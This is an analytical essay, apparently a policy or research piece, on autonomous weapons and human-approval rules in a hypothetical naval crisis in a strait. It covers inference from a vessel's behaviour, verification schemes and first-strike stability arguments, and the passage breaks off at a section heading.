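Doctrine, procurement and exercises are mostly evidence of what a state could do. A published rule requiring human approval is some evidence of what it would do, because officers train by it, although they may abandon it in a war. Kallenborn adds that a force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its training, organisation and leadership, which leaves evidence in manuals and courses that outsiders can see if the state is open enough.

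Procurement documents give analysts more detail. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports on one large effort to use them. A tender for target-recognition software shows that a navy wants its vessels to recognise warships, but not whether a vessel will then alert an operator or attack. A government that knows its rivals read its tenders can also publish misleading ones.

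Exercises are better evidence of whether a weapon can operate autonomously than of whether it is set to do so. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that a militarily useful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in its autonomous mode, and that a state could hardly hide testing on that scale. However, a navy can have operators approve every shot while foreign ships are watching, and practise firing without approval in a simulator.

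The other side can infer the current setting only from the vessel's behaviour, most obviously its reaction time. If the vessel fires sooner than a person could look at a screen and decide, no human made the decision at that moment. But an operator may have approved an attack on a particular ship an hour earlier, to be carried out if that ship crossed a certain line. A fast shot at an incoming missile or an empty drone is even weaker evidence, because the human-approval rule does not cover such targets.

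Large numbers of weapons can also suggest autonomy. Kallenborn doubts that individual operators could control each of several hundred drones, although drones following pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes could look much the same. Drones that adapt to events are more likely to be autonomous. Altmann suggests counting the groups that manoeuvre independently and asking whether the owner could plausibly have enough operators for them.

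Radio traffic can indicate whether a human approved an attack, because the operator needs a picture from the vessel and has to send an answer back. An autonomous weapon can do without a constant link, as Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes, so a long silence before a shot suggests autonomy but does not prove it. The drones in Ukraine that trail an optical fibre are under human control but need no radio link, and an attack that someone approved in advance needs no message at the time. Radio traffic does not prove human approval either, since an encrypted signal might carry an approval, a routine position report or nothing at all.

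An observer can learn most about an uncrewed vessel's autonomy from how it behaves under jamming. If the vessel attacks a warship that arrived after its link failed, nobody can have approved the attack unless a backup link survived. If it holds fire, the observer learns less, because the delegating state may have excluded that kind of target or not yet declared an alert. The vessel may also have changed its autonomy setting when the link failed, in which case the observer learns nothing about the earlier setting. A navy that jams its rival's communications to run this test risks inadvertent escalation.

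Any wreckage left after an attack may help show whether a weapon was autonomous. Kallenborn sees strong evidence of autonomy if a drone had no means of receiving commands, and strong evidence against it if the drone had no specialised AI chip. The second test suits drones that recognise targets by camera, but it seems too broad, because the autonomous, radar-seeking Harpy predates such chips. Evidence may also be hard to recover, since military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a vessel in the strait would probably sink.

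### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far one of these clues should change an estimate. The numbers here are only illustrative. The approving state is watching an exercise in which one of its rival's vessels has orders to shoot at a target barge that stands in for a crewed warship. The delegating state uses its autonomous setting only some of the time, so before the shot the observers give a probability of 0.5 that it is on. The vessel then fires within two seconds of the barge crossing a line. Suppose such speed has a probability of 0.9 if the vessel is autonomous, and 0.3 if a person approved the attack beforehand. The probability that the vessel is autonomous, given the fast shot, is

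(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

In 100 such exercises, the vessel would be autonomous in 50 and fire fast in 45 of those. In the other 50, it would fire fast in 15. Observers who conclude from a fast shot that the vessel is autonomous would therefore be wrong in 15 of 60 cases, or one in four.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. After the same shot, observers who began at 0.2 would end at 0.43 and observers who began at 0.8 would end at 0.92, and both groups would have reasoned correctly.

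Watching more shots may add little evidence, because the shots may not be independent. Three independent fast shots would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.96. But if one officer approved the whole afternoon's firing in advance, all three would be fast for the same reason, and the second and third would add almost nothing.

The delegating state can also make this clue less reliable. Suppose it programs its autonomous vessels to wait ten seconds before half of the shots they would otherwise fire fast. The probability of a fast shot from an autonomous vessel drops to 0.45, and a fast shot now raises the estimate only to 0.6. A slow shot now lowers the estimate to 0.44, rather than to about 0.13. A ten-second delay would do little harm in an exercise, though it might do a good deal of harm in battle.

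The estimate also goes out of date. If the vessel's owner has a 20 per cent chance of changing the setting each hour, in either direction, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.65 after one hour and to about 0.52 after five. By then the observers know hardly more than they did at the start. This is perhaps the largest difference from counting missiles, because a missile count is usually still accurate the next day.

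### Assuming that the rival thinks alike

In practice, analysts start from different probabilities. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, and to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is.

Analysts who assume that the rival works as their own side does are *mirror-imaging*. In the strait, they would misjudge the 0.3 probability of a fast shot from a vessel under human control. The approving state's analysts know that their own operators often approve attacks in advance, so they might put it at 0.6. After a fast shot, they would then think the probability that the vessel is autonomous is 0.6 rather than 0.75, and be too relaxed about it. The delegating state's analysts know that fast shots in their own fleet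 nearly always come from machines. If they put the probability of a fast shot under human control at 0.1, a fast shot by the approving state would make them 90% confident that the vessel is autonomous, and they may conclude that the human-approval rule is a sham.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, found that Chinese writers used the United States as a benchmark and a model. Many Chinese strategists took two White House reports on AI in 2016 as signals that America meant to make AI a national strategy, and in 2017 China issued its own national plan. This may have been mirror-imaging, since Chinese government documents of that kind often do set out plans that ministries and companies must follow, but the articles do not prove it. American analysts have often made the mistake Jervis described, treating China's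 AI strategy as a masterplan imposed from the top.

Two states can both endorse human command of weapons and mean different things by it. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study of Chinese military writing, found that most writers expect humans to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but to exert only limited control over machines at the tactical level. An American officer who hears a Chinese counterpart insist on human command could easily suppose that a person will approve each attack, when the counterpart may mean only that a person starts the operation.

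### Assuming the worst

Assuming the worst can be a sensible precaution. If there is a 75 per cent chance that a rival's vessel will fire without human control, the captain of a crewed ship should keep out of range. But staff officers make a mistake when they treat that precaution as a finding and report that the rival's weapons are autonomous. A second office may then add its own margin of safety to the report, so that the government receives a 75 per cent estimate as fact.

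China and the United States each seem to overrate the other's military AI. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, studied 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 for *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*. It found that Chinese officers, engineers and academics tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. According to *The US Factor*, a popular view in Washington held that China had already overtaken the United States in AI, while the Chinese articles were mostly about catching up. The two countries can't both be behind, so at least one of these views must be wrong. Some of the alarm may come from engineers who describe the other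 side as ahead to win funding, but readers in the other country can't tell which part.

Two wargames give some evidence of what people do when they cannot judge a rival's technology. *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security. The players acted as a nuclear power in a crisis over an ally, against a rival whose moves the designers had scripted. Some players, chosen at random, received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. The rest knew only that the rival had AI.

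In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. Players without the estimate chose medium-strength signals, meant to test the rival, in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for players who had it. They chose the mildest signals 4 times, while the other group chose them 10 times. Across all responses, however, the two groups' average level of escalation did not differ significantly. The clearest effect came in the last round, after the rival had struck airfields, ports and satellites with conventional weapons. Players without the estimate hit back significantly harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that a strong blow would make up for what they did not know.

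The game gives modest support to the view that uncertainty about a rival's machines is itself a risk. The sample was tiny, each player's three choices were not independent, and CSIS wants more non-American players. The game also varied what players knew about AI across a whole state, including its intelligence analysis, rather than whether they knew a weapon would fire on its own. Players in the strait might behave differently, and testing this would be fairly cheap.

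### Taking statements for practice

Some errors come from what governments say about themselves. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. A foreign analyst who quotes those officials accurately will wrongly conclude that American doctrine is close to the approving state's. If the analyst later sees an American weapon fire without an operator, it will look like a broken promise, even though American policy permits it.

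American analysts, by contrast, have too little official Chinese text to work with. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for "intelligentized" warfare and keeps its definitions deliberately vague. Analysts therefore turn to commentaries and journals. RAND (2026), for instance, used more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with officers' public statements and media reports.

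Such articles are more useful for learning what Chinese officers worry about than for estimating what a Chinese drone is allowed to do, because most people who write about military AI believe in it. *The US Factor* acknowledges that its 140 articles do not represent the Chinese military's official stance. It found only a few cautious writers, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Caution may be more common among officers who never publish on the subject.

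High-level plans are also poor indicators of how AI is developing in practice, according to CSET's study of the 58 articles. In *AI weapons in China's military innovation*, published by Brookings, Elsa Kania looked at weapons programmes instead, but still found it unclear how mature the systems were and how much autonomy the PLA had given them. Her conclusion dates from 2020, but nothing in the more recent studies of Chinese writing would show which autonomy setting a vessel is on.

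### Telling offence from defence

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why this uncertainty affects security as well as the accuracy of each side's judgements. It asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state can protect itself without threatening anyone when defence has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look different. But if attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same, even a state that arms only for defence frightens its neighbours, a situation Jervis called "doubly dangerous". In the cases between these extremes, states get some protection either from the difficulty of attacking or from the visible difference between weapons.

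Sacks thinks that China and the United States are heading into the doubly dangerous world, partly because secrecy around their autonomous weapons hides what the weapons are for. That is probably true, but openness would not fully solve the problem, because a state can change what a weapon is for by changing its software settings. If the delegating state programs a vessel to fire at any warship within ten kilometres of the islet, which its own troops hold, the vessel is defending them. If the state changes the zone's coordinates to the approving state's harbour mouth, the same vessel is blockading a port. A vessel's location is a better guide to its purpose than its design, because a vessel that stays in home waters poses less of a threat wherever its firing zone is set.

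### Reveal or conceal

A state can correct its rival's estimate by showing what its weapons do, but this also helps the rival defeat them. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2019 article by Green and Long on secret military capabilities, describes this as a trade-off between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. A state has to reveal a capability for it to deter, but the adversary may then develop countermeasures. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

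By these criteria, a delegating state should be willing to show that its vessels can hit targets on their own, but reluctant to show how they choose those targets. Other states already have similar technology, and a rival cannot stop the vessels just by knowing that they work. Knowing how they choose targets would make them much easier to counter. A rival that learns the software ignores anything shorter than 40 metres will send 35-metre boats, and one that learns which radar signals attract fire will put transmitters on rafts as decoys.

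Sacks, who sorts cases by whether a weapon is predictable and whether the rival knows it, argues for open testing. A test reduces both the owner's and the rival's uncertainty about the weapon, and he thinks a large public demonstration would deter more than secrecy. He also cites Green and Long for the idea that after seeing one new capability, China would infer that the United States was hiding others. He counts this as a benefit, but it also encourages the worst-case reasoning that makes estimates unreliable.

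The main objection to open tests is that they can expose weaknesses. If a vessel mistakes a fishing boat for a corvette in front of foreign observers, the rival learns that it could disguise its corvettes as fishing boats. Owners will therefore prefer easy, scripted tests, which a sensible rival will give little weight. Sacks acknowledges the tension between realistic testing and keeping information from foreign collectors, but does not resolve it. A possible compromise is to let foreigners see the result of a test but not the sensor data. That would show how reliable the vessel was in that day's conditions, but not how it would behave against an enemy trying to fool it.

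States have combined concealment and disclosure before. The United States flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in secret for years before admitting that it existed, and Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses it as one case for examining what a government gains by choosing what to show and when. A crisis can lead a state to reveal a capability it had kept secret. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* argues that a state may do so as a substitute for military action, to lower the risk in a contest of nerve, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. China may lean towards concealment. A 2013 study by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, cited by Sacks, argued that unpredictability strengthens deterrence.

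The state that requires an operator to approve each shot has a harder task, because it would want to show that its vessels will always wait for approval. Past occasions on which they waited can't prove this, however many there are, whereas one successful shot proves that a vessel can fire alone.

### Whether anyone can verify a human-approval rule

Since inspectors cannot establish beforehand that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously, Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to check afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack. Their scheme relies on a *hash*, a short code that a computer derives from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, it works roughly as follows:

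1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box" on the console, whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record with the time of the command to fire.
3. The console sends the hash and the time over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon, which has logged the moment of firing. The command has to come before the shot.
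4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes, which contain no useful military information.
5. If another state challenges an attack, or a random draw selects it, the owner hands over the full record once it has lost its military value, perhaps months later. The inspectors compute its hash and compare.

This is a clever way around the secrecy problem that uses ordinary technology. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) records that the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed a similar use of cryptography in 1990, so that NATO and the Soviet Union could declare their conventional forces in Europe and verify the declarations. But a matching hash proves only that nobody altered the record after making it, not that the operator thought about the target or that the picture on the screen was genuine. A state could seat an officer at a console and let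 software issue the command. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and Altmann lists cheating among the problems that still need systematic study.

Jamming can leave even an honest state unable to prove that an operator approved an attack. Suppose an operator in the approving state approves an attack on a particular ship, and the link fails before the vessel fires. The console's glass box holds a valid hash, but the hash cannot reach the vessel's box, so half of the proof is missing. If the vessel then sinks, its box is lost too. Lost links and sunk vessels would both be common in a war between equals, and the attacks that raised the most suspicion would have the least complete records.

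More recent work does not remove these limits. Ideally, a vessel's computer would prove which software it was running when it fired. Cloud-computing companies already use a version of this, called *attestation*. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which covers AI chips rather than weapons, finds a substantial though narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a kind that could resist a state with physical access to the chip. A navy has unlimited physical access to its own vessels. Inspecting the AI model itself cannot yet replace attestation. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for interpreting neural networks are too immature to provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

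Kallenborn also favours checking after the fact, but by collecting and examining downed drones, which needs no cooperation from the owner. He expects this to discourage the most flagrant violations without stopping autonomous attacks altogether. Gubrud and Altmann are more confident in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, where they claim that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would leave no state willing to risk breaking a ban for uncertain military gains. In their 2013 paper they are more guarded. They consider the approach sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets, but say that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. Those matters would surely include a fleet that could decide who controls a strait.

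Political conditions for any such scheme are poor. In February 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. An agreement to require human approval would not be unusual if it had no checks. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, though it considers those agreements fragile.

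Even a perfect verification scheme would cover only past attacks. If the approving state showed that a person had approved every shot its vessels had fired in ten years, the delegating state would have good reason to believe that the vessels follow this rule on peacetime patrols. The delegating state would still have to guess whether the approving state would keep the rule after losing its first ships, and a software update could remove the approval requirement overnight.

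## Whether a human-approval rule makes a state slower and invites a first strike

The main strategic objection to a human-approval rule is that it makes a state slow to fire, and that a slow state tempts its rival to attack. The argument has five steps:

1. Approving an attack takes time.
2. Time decides engagements.
3. The approving state therefore defends itself less well than a state that lets machines fire.
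4. Both sides know this.
5. One side or both therefore gain by striking first.

Analysts can test much of the argument about time and defence with simple arithmetic, and wargames add a little evidence. The claims about what each side knows and would gain by attacking depend on how governments reason about each other when they are afraid. Strategists have studied this reasoning since the 1950s, mostly without data.

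### Forty drones in a minute

Suppose 40 attack drones reach the flotilla of a state that requires human approval within 60 seconds of each other. Four operators share the work of approving shots, each needs 8 seconds per drone, and the guns never miss. Together they approve one shot every 2 seconds on average, so the guns engage about 30 drones and about 10 get through. Guns that fired without waiting for approval would engage all 40.

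The number of drones the operators can handle is the number of operators times the length of the raid, divided by the time per approval. Six operators could approve 45 shots in the minute, and four could approve all 40 if a forward radar gave them an extra 20 seconds. But the attacker can then send 80 drones, which probably costs less than training more operators. Approval may not be the slowest stage, though. If the guns can engage only 25 drones a minute, 15 get through whether or not anyone has to approve the shots.

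Approving the whole salvo at once removes the limit. An officer sees forty tracks closing in formation, takes 8 seconds to judge the group, and clears the guns to fire on all of them, leaving 52 seconds to shoot. This arguably satisfies the rule, because a person has considered those particular contacts. But the officer has spent a fifth of a second on each one and could easily miss a rescue helicopter flying among them.

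In this case the approving state could simply leave its guns on automatic, which its rule allows because nobody is aboard the drones. The limit of 30 applies only if the operators cannot tell whether the contacts carry people, or if the attacker mixes crewed aircraft and boats in with the drones. A capable attacker would try to create that doubt. Still, the raid is a weaker argument against human approval than it first appears, and is mainly a reason not to extend the rule to targets with nobody aboard.

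### When a delay matters

Whether an eight-second approval delay matters depends on how long the enemy's weapon takes to arrive. Say two rival vessels detect each other at the same moment from 60 kilometres apart. The delegating state's vessel fires at once, and its missile, flying at 300 metres a second, takes 200 seconds to arrive. The approving state's vessel fires its own missile 8 seconds after the first launch, long before the first missile hits. At two kilometres, the first missile would sink the approving state's vessel before its operator had decided. With these numbers, the delay prevents the vessel from firing only within 2.4 kilometres.

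If twenty vessels ask the same four operators for approval at once, the last vessel waits 40 seconds, and the dangerous range grows to 12 kilometres. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) considers link delays of up to a few seconds and thinking times of a few minutes, and argues that many situations would not leave time for them. If an operator takes three minutes to think, the vessel is at risk from anything within 54 kilometres, which would cover most of a fight in a strait.

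The state that requires human approval therefore loses most when the fight is close or the decision is hard, such as when a radar contact could be a corvette or a ferry. Hard decisions are also the ones where a person is most likely to prevent a mistake.

### The price of firing faster

A state that avoids the delay by letting machines fire without human approval accepts their mistakes. For example, a machine might wrongly attack one in every 1,000 neutral contacts it meets. If it met 50 a day in a busy strait, it would meet 3,000 over a 60-day crisis and wrongly attack three of them on average. The chance of no wrongful attacks in that time would be about 5 per cent.

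If the chance of a forty-drone raid during those 60 days is 10 per cent, the approving state should expect one drone to get through on average (10 drones times 0.1), while the delegating state should expect three wrongful attacks. If a drone getting through is as bad as a wrongful attack, delegation is the better choice only when the chance of a raid is above 30 per cent. The two harms are not equal, however, because a drone that gets through may sink a ship and kill its crew, while an attack on a neutral freighter may kill foreign sailors and start the war that the weapons were supposed to deter.

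Two adjustments make the comparison more favourable to the machine. First, people make mistakes too, so the machine's error rate should be compared with the operators'. If the operators wrongly approved one neutral contact in 3,000, they would cause one wrongful attack in the same 60 days. Second, the delegating state need not leave its vessels on the autonomous setting all the time. Over six hours a vessel meets about 12 neutral contacts, and the chance of a wrongful attack is little more than 1 per cent. Delegating for a few hours on good warning is much less risky than delegating for two months, although a state that is about to suffer a surprise attack does not have good warning.

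The approving state could speed up its decisions by having software recommend each one, but this may weaken the human judgement it wants to keep. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A navy that cuts approval from 8 seconds to 2 in this way may make as many errors as the software would alone, even though a human approves each decision.

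### Jamming and the evidence from wargames

Approval may never reach a weapon if its radio link is jammed, as drone operators in Ukraine have found. Burgess Laird of RAND lists this weakness among the reasons American planners want autonomous weapons.

In the strait, vulnerability to jamming may be the largest disadvantage of the human-approval rule. If the approving state has 20 uncrewed vessels and jamming cuts off 15 of them, only five can return fire against crewed warships. The other 15 are undamaged and fully armed but have to hold fire. The delegating state can thus take them out of the fight at a moment it chooses, without sinking any. If the approving state jams back, it may disrupt the delegating state's coordination, but that state's vessels can keep shooting within their limits.

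A RAND wargame gives some support to this. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to a ground fight between American and Russian companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. Their rules covered remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, and countermeasures such as jamming. The remotely operated vehicles had "distinct disadvantages that were easily exploitable" compared with both the autonomous and the crewed ones. Players used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and often deliberately as bait.

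This is weak evidence about human approval. The participants played two games, a baseline and one with the new vehicles. The designers had written the vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the result partly follows from that assumption. A remotely operated vehicle also needs its link far more than the approving state's vessels do, since they need theirs only for approval. Crewed vehicles, in which people also made the decisions, did better than remotely operated ones too, so the remotely operated vehicles apparently did worse because of the distance between the person and the weapon.

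The approving state can therefore keep its rule workable by protecting its communication links. It could keep crewed ships near the uncrewed vessels, or pass messages from vessel to vessel within line of sight, which, as Altmann and Sauer note, need not reveal a vessel's position. Operators can also approve attacks on particular ships before the jamming starts. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, keeping crewed ships close to the fight puts sailors at risk, which uncrewed vessels were supposed to avoid.

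The autonomous vessel may also fail to work. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* reports that in Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than two kilometres away, could not use its sensors and weapons while moving, and had a much shorter remote-control range than its makers expected. A state whose machines perform like that loses little by requiring human approval. Kallenborn adds that weapons which recognise targets by camera depend on their training data, and may fail in fog or when something partly hides the target. An enemy can create such conditions, much as it can jam signals.

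A state that requires human approval defends itself less well in some fights, mainly those at close range, against mixed raids or under heavy jamming. How much worse it does depends more on its radios, radars and crews than on the seconds a person takes to decide.

### What each side would have to know

A second RAND study, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), addressed restraint more directly. The US Air Force wanted to know whether China, Russia or the United States had "exploitable vulnerabilities due to ethical or cultural limits" on military AI. Morgan and colleagues did the research in 2017 and 2018, and warned on publication that it no longer described the current state of the field.

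Even if a human-approval rule makes a state slower, a rival can exploit the rule only if it believes the state will follow it, can bring about the kind of fight in which the rule puts the state at a disadvantage, and can win enough before the state changes its weapons' autonomy setting. Jamming makes it fairly easy to bring about such a fight. The rival will find it harder to know whether the state will follow the rule, because nobody can reliably tell a vessel's autonomy setting from outside.

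The approving state also knows how slowly its own operators work, since it has watched them in exercises, while the delegating state has to guess. If the delegating state thinks there is an even chance that the rule is a sham, it should expect 5 drones to get through in the forty-drone raid instead of 10. Secrecy about the setting therefore reduces the delegating state's temptation to attack but not the approving state's fear, so if the rule does invite a first strike, the approving state may well be the one to launch it.

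Requiring human approval slows a state's response to an attack, but it need not slow an attack the state has planned. Operators can study and approve every target ship the night before, and all the vessels can then fire at the same second. The rule therefore makes going second worse for the approving state without making it harder to go first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could go to war because each fears the other will attack out of fear. His example was a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because he thinks the other is about to.

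Fear of being attacked can lead a state to strike first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state in the strait loses nothing if there is peace, 40 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. A state that strikes first still loses 40 because war is then certain. If it waits and believes the chance of being attacked is *p*, its expected loss is 100*p*, so waiting is worse than striking when *p* is above 0.4.

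If slow approval weakens the approving state's defense, so that it loses 160 when struck first, the condition becomes 160*p* > 40 and the threshold falls to 0.25. A smaller suspicion is now enough to make the state attack, even though it has become no more aggressive.

In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) expresses the same test as a comparison between two mistakes. Attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful brings a loss of 40 here. Waiting for a rival who does attack brings an extra loss of 60 (100 instead of 40). The state should strike when the odds of an attack are greater than 40 to 60, which is again a probability of 0.4. Slow approval raises the extra loss from wrongly waiting to 120 and leaves the loss from wrongly attacking unchanged.

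Schelling found that two sides' fears of attack do not feed on each other if both sides calculate coolly and have the same information. Under those conditions, the approving state's worry about an attack would not start a cycle in which the delegating state worries about that worry, and so on until someone fires. Schelling gave each side a basic chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. If both chances are below the threshold at which the other side would strike first, both sides wait and their fears do not make war more likely. If one chance is above it, war becomes certain.

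In the strait, suppose each side's basic chance of attacking is 0.3. If both states have a threshold of 0.4, both wait. If slow approval lowers the approving state's threshold to 0.25, that state prefers to strike. The delegating state expects this and tries to strike first. The change in one side's defences has turned a 30 per cent risk of attack from each side into certain war. But the rule has this effect only if the basic chance is between 0.25 and 0.4. At 0.1 both sides would wait with or without the rule, and at 0.5 they would fight anyway.

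These are high probabilities. Few governments ever believe there is a one-in-four chance of an imminent attack, and one that does can usually wait another day and keep talking. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argued that preemptive wars almost never happen. That history suggests starting from a low estimate of how likely preemption is, but it is about forces under human control, so it cannot rule out that machines will make preemption more common.

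### How slowness can also calm a rival

The rule could also make the delegating state more or less likely to strike first, an effect not yet included in the numbers. Striking first is more tempting against a slow rival, because it hits back less hard. This might lower the delegating state's loss from striking first from 40 to 30 and its threshold from 0.4 to 0.3. But a rival whose operators check every shot is also less likely to attack by mistake. If this reduces the approving state's basic chance of attacking from 0.3 to 0.1, the delegating state is further from its threshold than before.

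Schelling also modeled errors in warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A state that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Its rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken attack and tends to adjust its own system in the same way. Both can end up worse off than if neither had adjusted.

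The human-approval rule amounts to a decision to accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose a tense month produces 30 false alarms, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making the delegating state's fleet launch a full salvo. The chance of at least one launch is 26 per cent, just enough to push the approving state over its threshold of 0.25. If human checks cut the chance per alarm to 0.1 per cent, the monthly risk is only 3 per cent. The danger in the strait thus comes partly from the delegating state's false alarms, and the approving state's slowness makes them more frightening. (Schelling assumed for convenience that an attack by mistake does as much damage as a planned one. A single stray missile would do much less.)

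He also pointed out that both sides can benefit if one of them is unable to achieve surprise, even in self-defence, because the other then has less reason to strike first. A human-approval rule gives only part of this benefit. It makes an accidental attack less likely, but a government that approves its targets in advance can still launch a deliberate surprise attack. To reassure its rival fully, the state with the rule would need forces that visibly could not attack by surprise, such as short-range vessels in home waters.

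Schelling saw that such restraint is hard to observe, and the same is true of an autonomy setting. How readily a state fires depends on how long it will wait to be sure and what risks it will accept in an emergency, and observers cannot learn either from its equipment.

His all-or-nothing result also depends on both sides calculating coolly. If people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous, each side's fear increases the other's. The householder sees the burglar's hand shake, grips his own gun more tightly, and frightens the burglar further. Governments in a crisis probably act partly from calculation and partly out of fear.

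### Losing at machine speed

Laird's RAND commentary applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. He expects a state that faces them to fear a sudden and powerful attack, have less time to decide, and feel pressure to preempt "for fear of having to strike second from a greatly weakened position". Once a war has begun, the fear of losing at machine speed could lead the slower side to escalate, possibly as far as using nuclear weapons.

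He was writing about the United States and Russia, with Russia lagging in AI. In his account, the state without the faster weapons fears them and feels pressure to shoot first, which fits the lower threshold of the state that requires human approval. Acting faster than an enemy like Iraq or Serbia can decide is useful, but he warns that doing so against a nuclear-armed state can deprive its leaders of the time they need to limit the war.

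The argument is more alarming if the two states have nuclear weapons. Air defences, command networks and early-warning radars often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030, in which NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to help drive out a Russian invasion force. NATO regards the attacks as part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow may take them for the start of an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces and feel pressure to use those forces while it still can.

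Autonomy did not create this problem. As Laird acknowledges, Russia already sees American precision weapons that way, and a human operator can approve a strike on a dual-purpose radar as easily as a machine can select it. Human approval helps only if the operator knows about the radar's nuclear role and has time to think about it. A navy could equally put the radar on a list of forbidden targets for its machines. Autonomous swarms may add the ability to hit many such targets at once, before anyone has explained what the strikes are for.

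Laird adds that weapons programmed to exploit every opening might advance during a lull in the fighting that the enemy meant as a sign of restraint. Vessels waiting for approval could cause such a lull even if no one intended it as a signal.

Michael Horowitz has studied the same fear for several years. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk abstract, traces the effects of autonomous weapons on deterrence to two properties, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. A state that requires human approval gives up some of that speed to keep control. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy, because a state that fights at machine speed can win sooner but can also lose sooner. In 2019, he and two co-authors added that if automation gives one side a clear conventional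 advantage, the weaker side may rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. Laird likewise expects Russia to invest in nuclear and hypersonic weapons before it tries to match American autonomy.

A state that requires human approval and fears a quick conventional defeat might keep the approval rule for its patrol vessels and compensate by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. This could be a more serious result of slowness than a first strike in the strait.

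By 2026 Horowitz had described how that might happen. Leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision may adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear weapons before the incoming ones land, or *pre-delegation*, which gives subordinates advance authority to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements. But he also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, militaries want weapons that work, and nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat. He concludes that the evidence needed to settle the question does not yet exist, because states have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces.

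Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic and describe two dangers that affect the strait differently. The first is that rival swarms operating close together, each programmed to react within a split second, could trigger each other. This requires fast-reacting weapons on both sides, and they write that the escalation they describe would not take effect where one side lacks autonomous weapons. The state that requires human approval has suitable vessels, but a person must approve any shot after an alarm, so the rule interrupts such an exchange as long as the state follows it.

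The other danger is deliberate attack. Uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's own soldiers, can be cheap, and can come from many directions at once, which makes them hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer think these traits together give a strong incentive to attack first. The incentive exists even if only one side has autonomous weapons, and it is probably stronger against a slow defender. If they are right about both dangers, the human-approval rule makes an accidental war less likely and a planned attack more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on whether the crisis was closer to an accidental war or a planned attack.

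### What would remove the urgency

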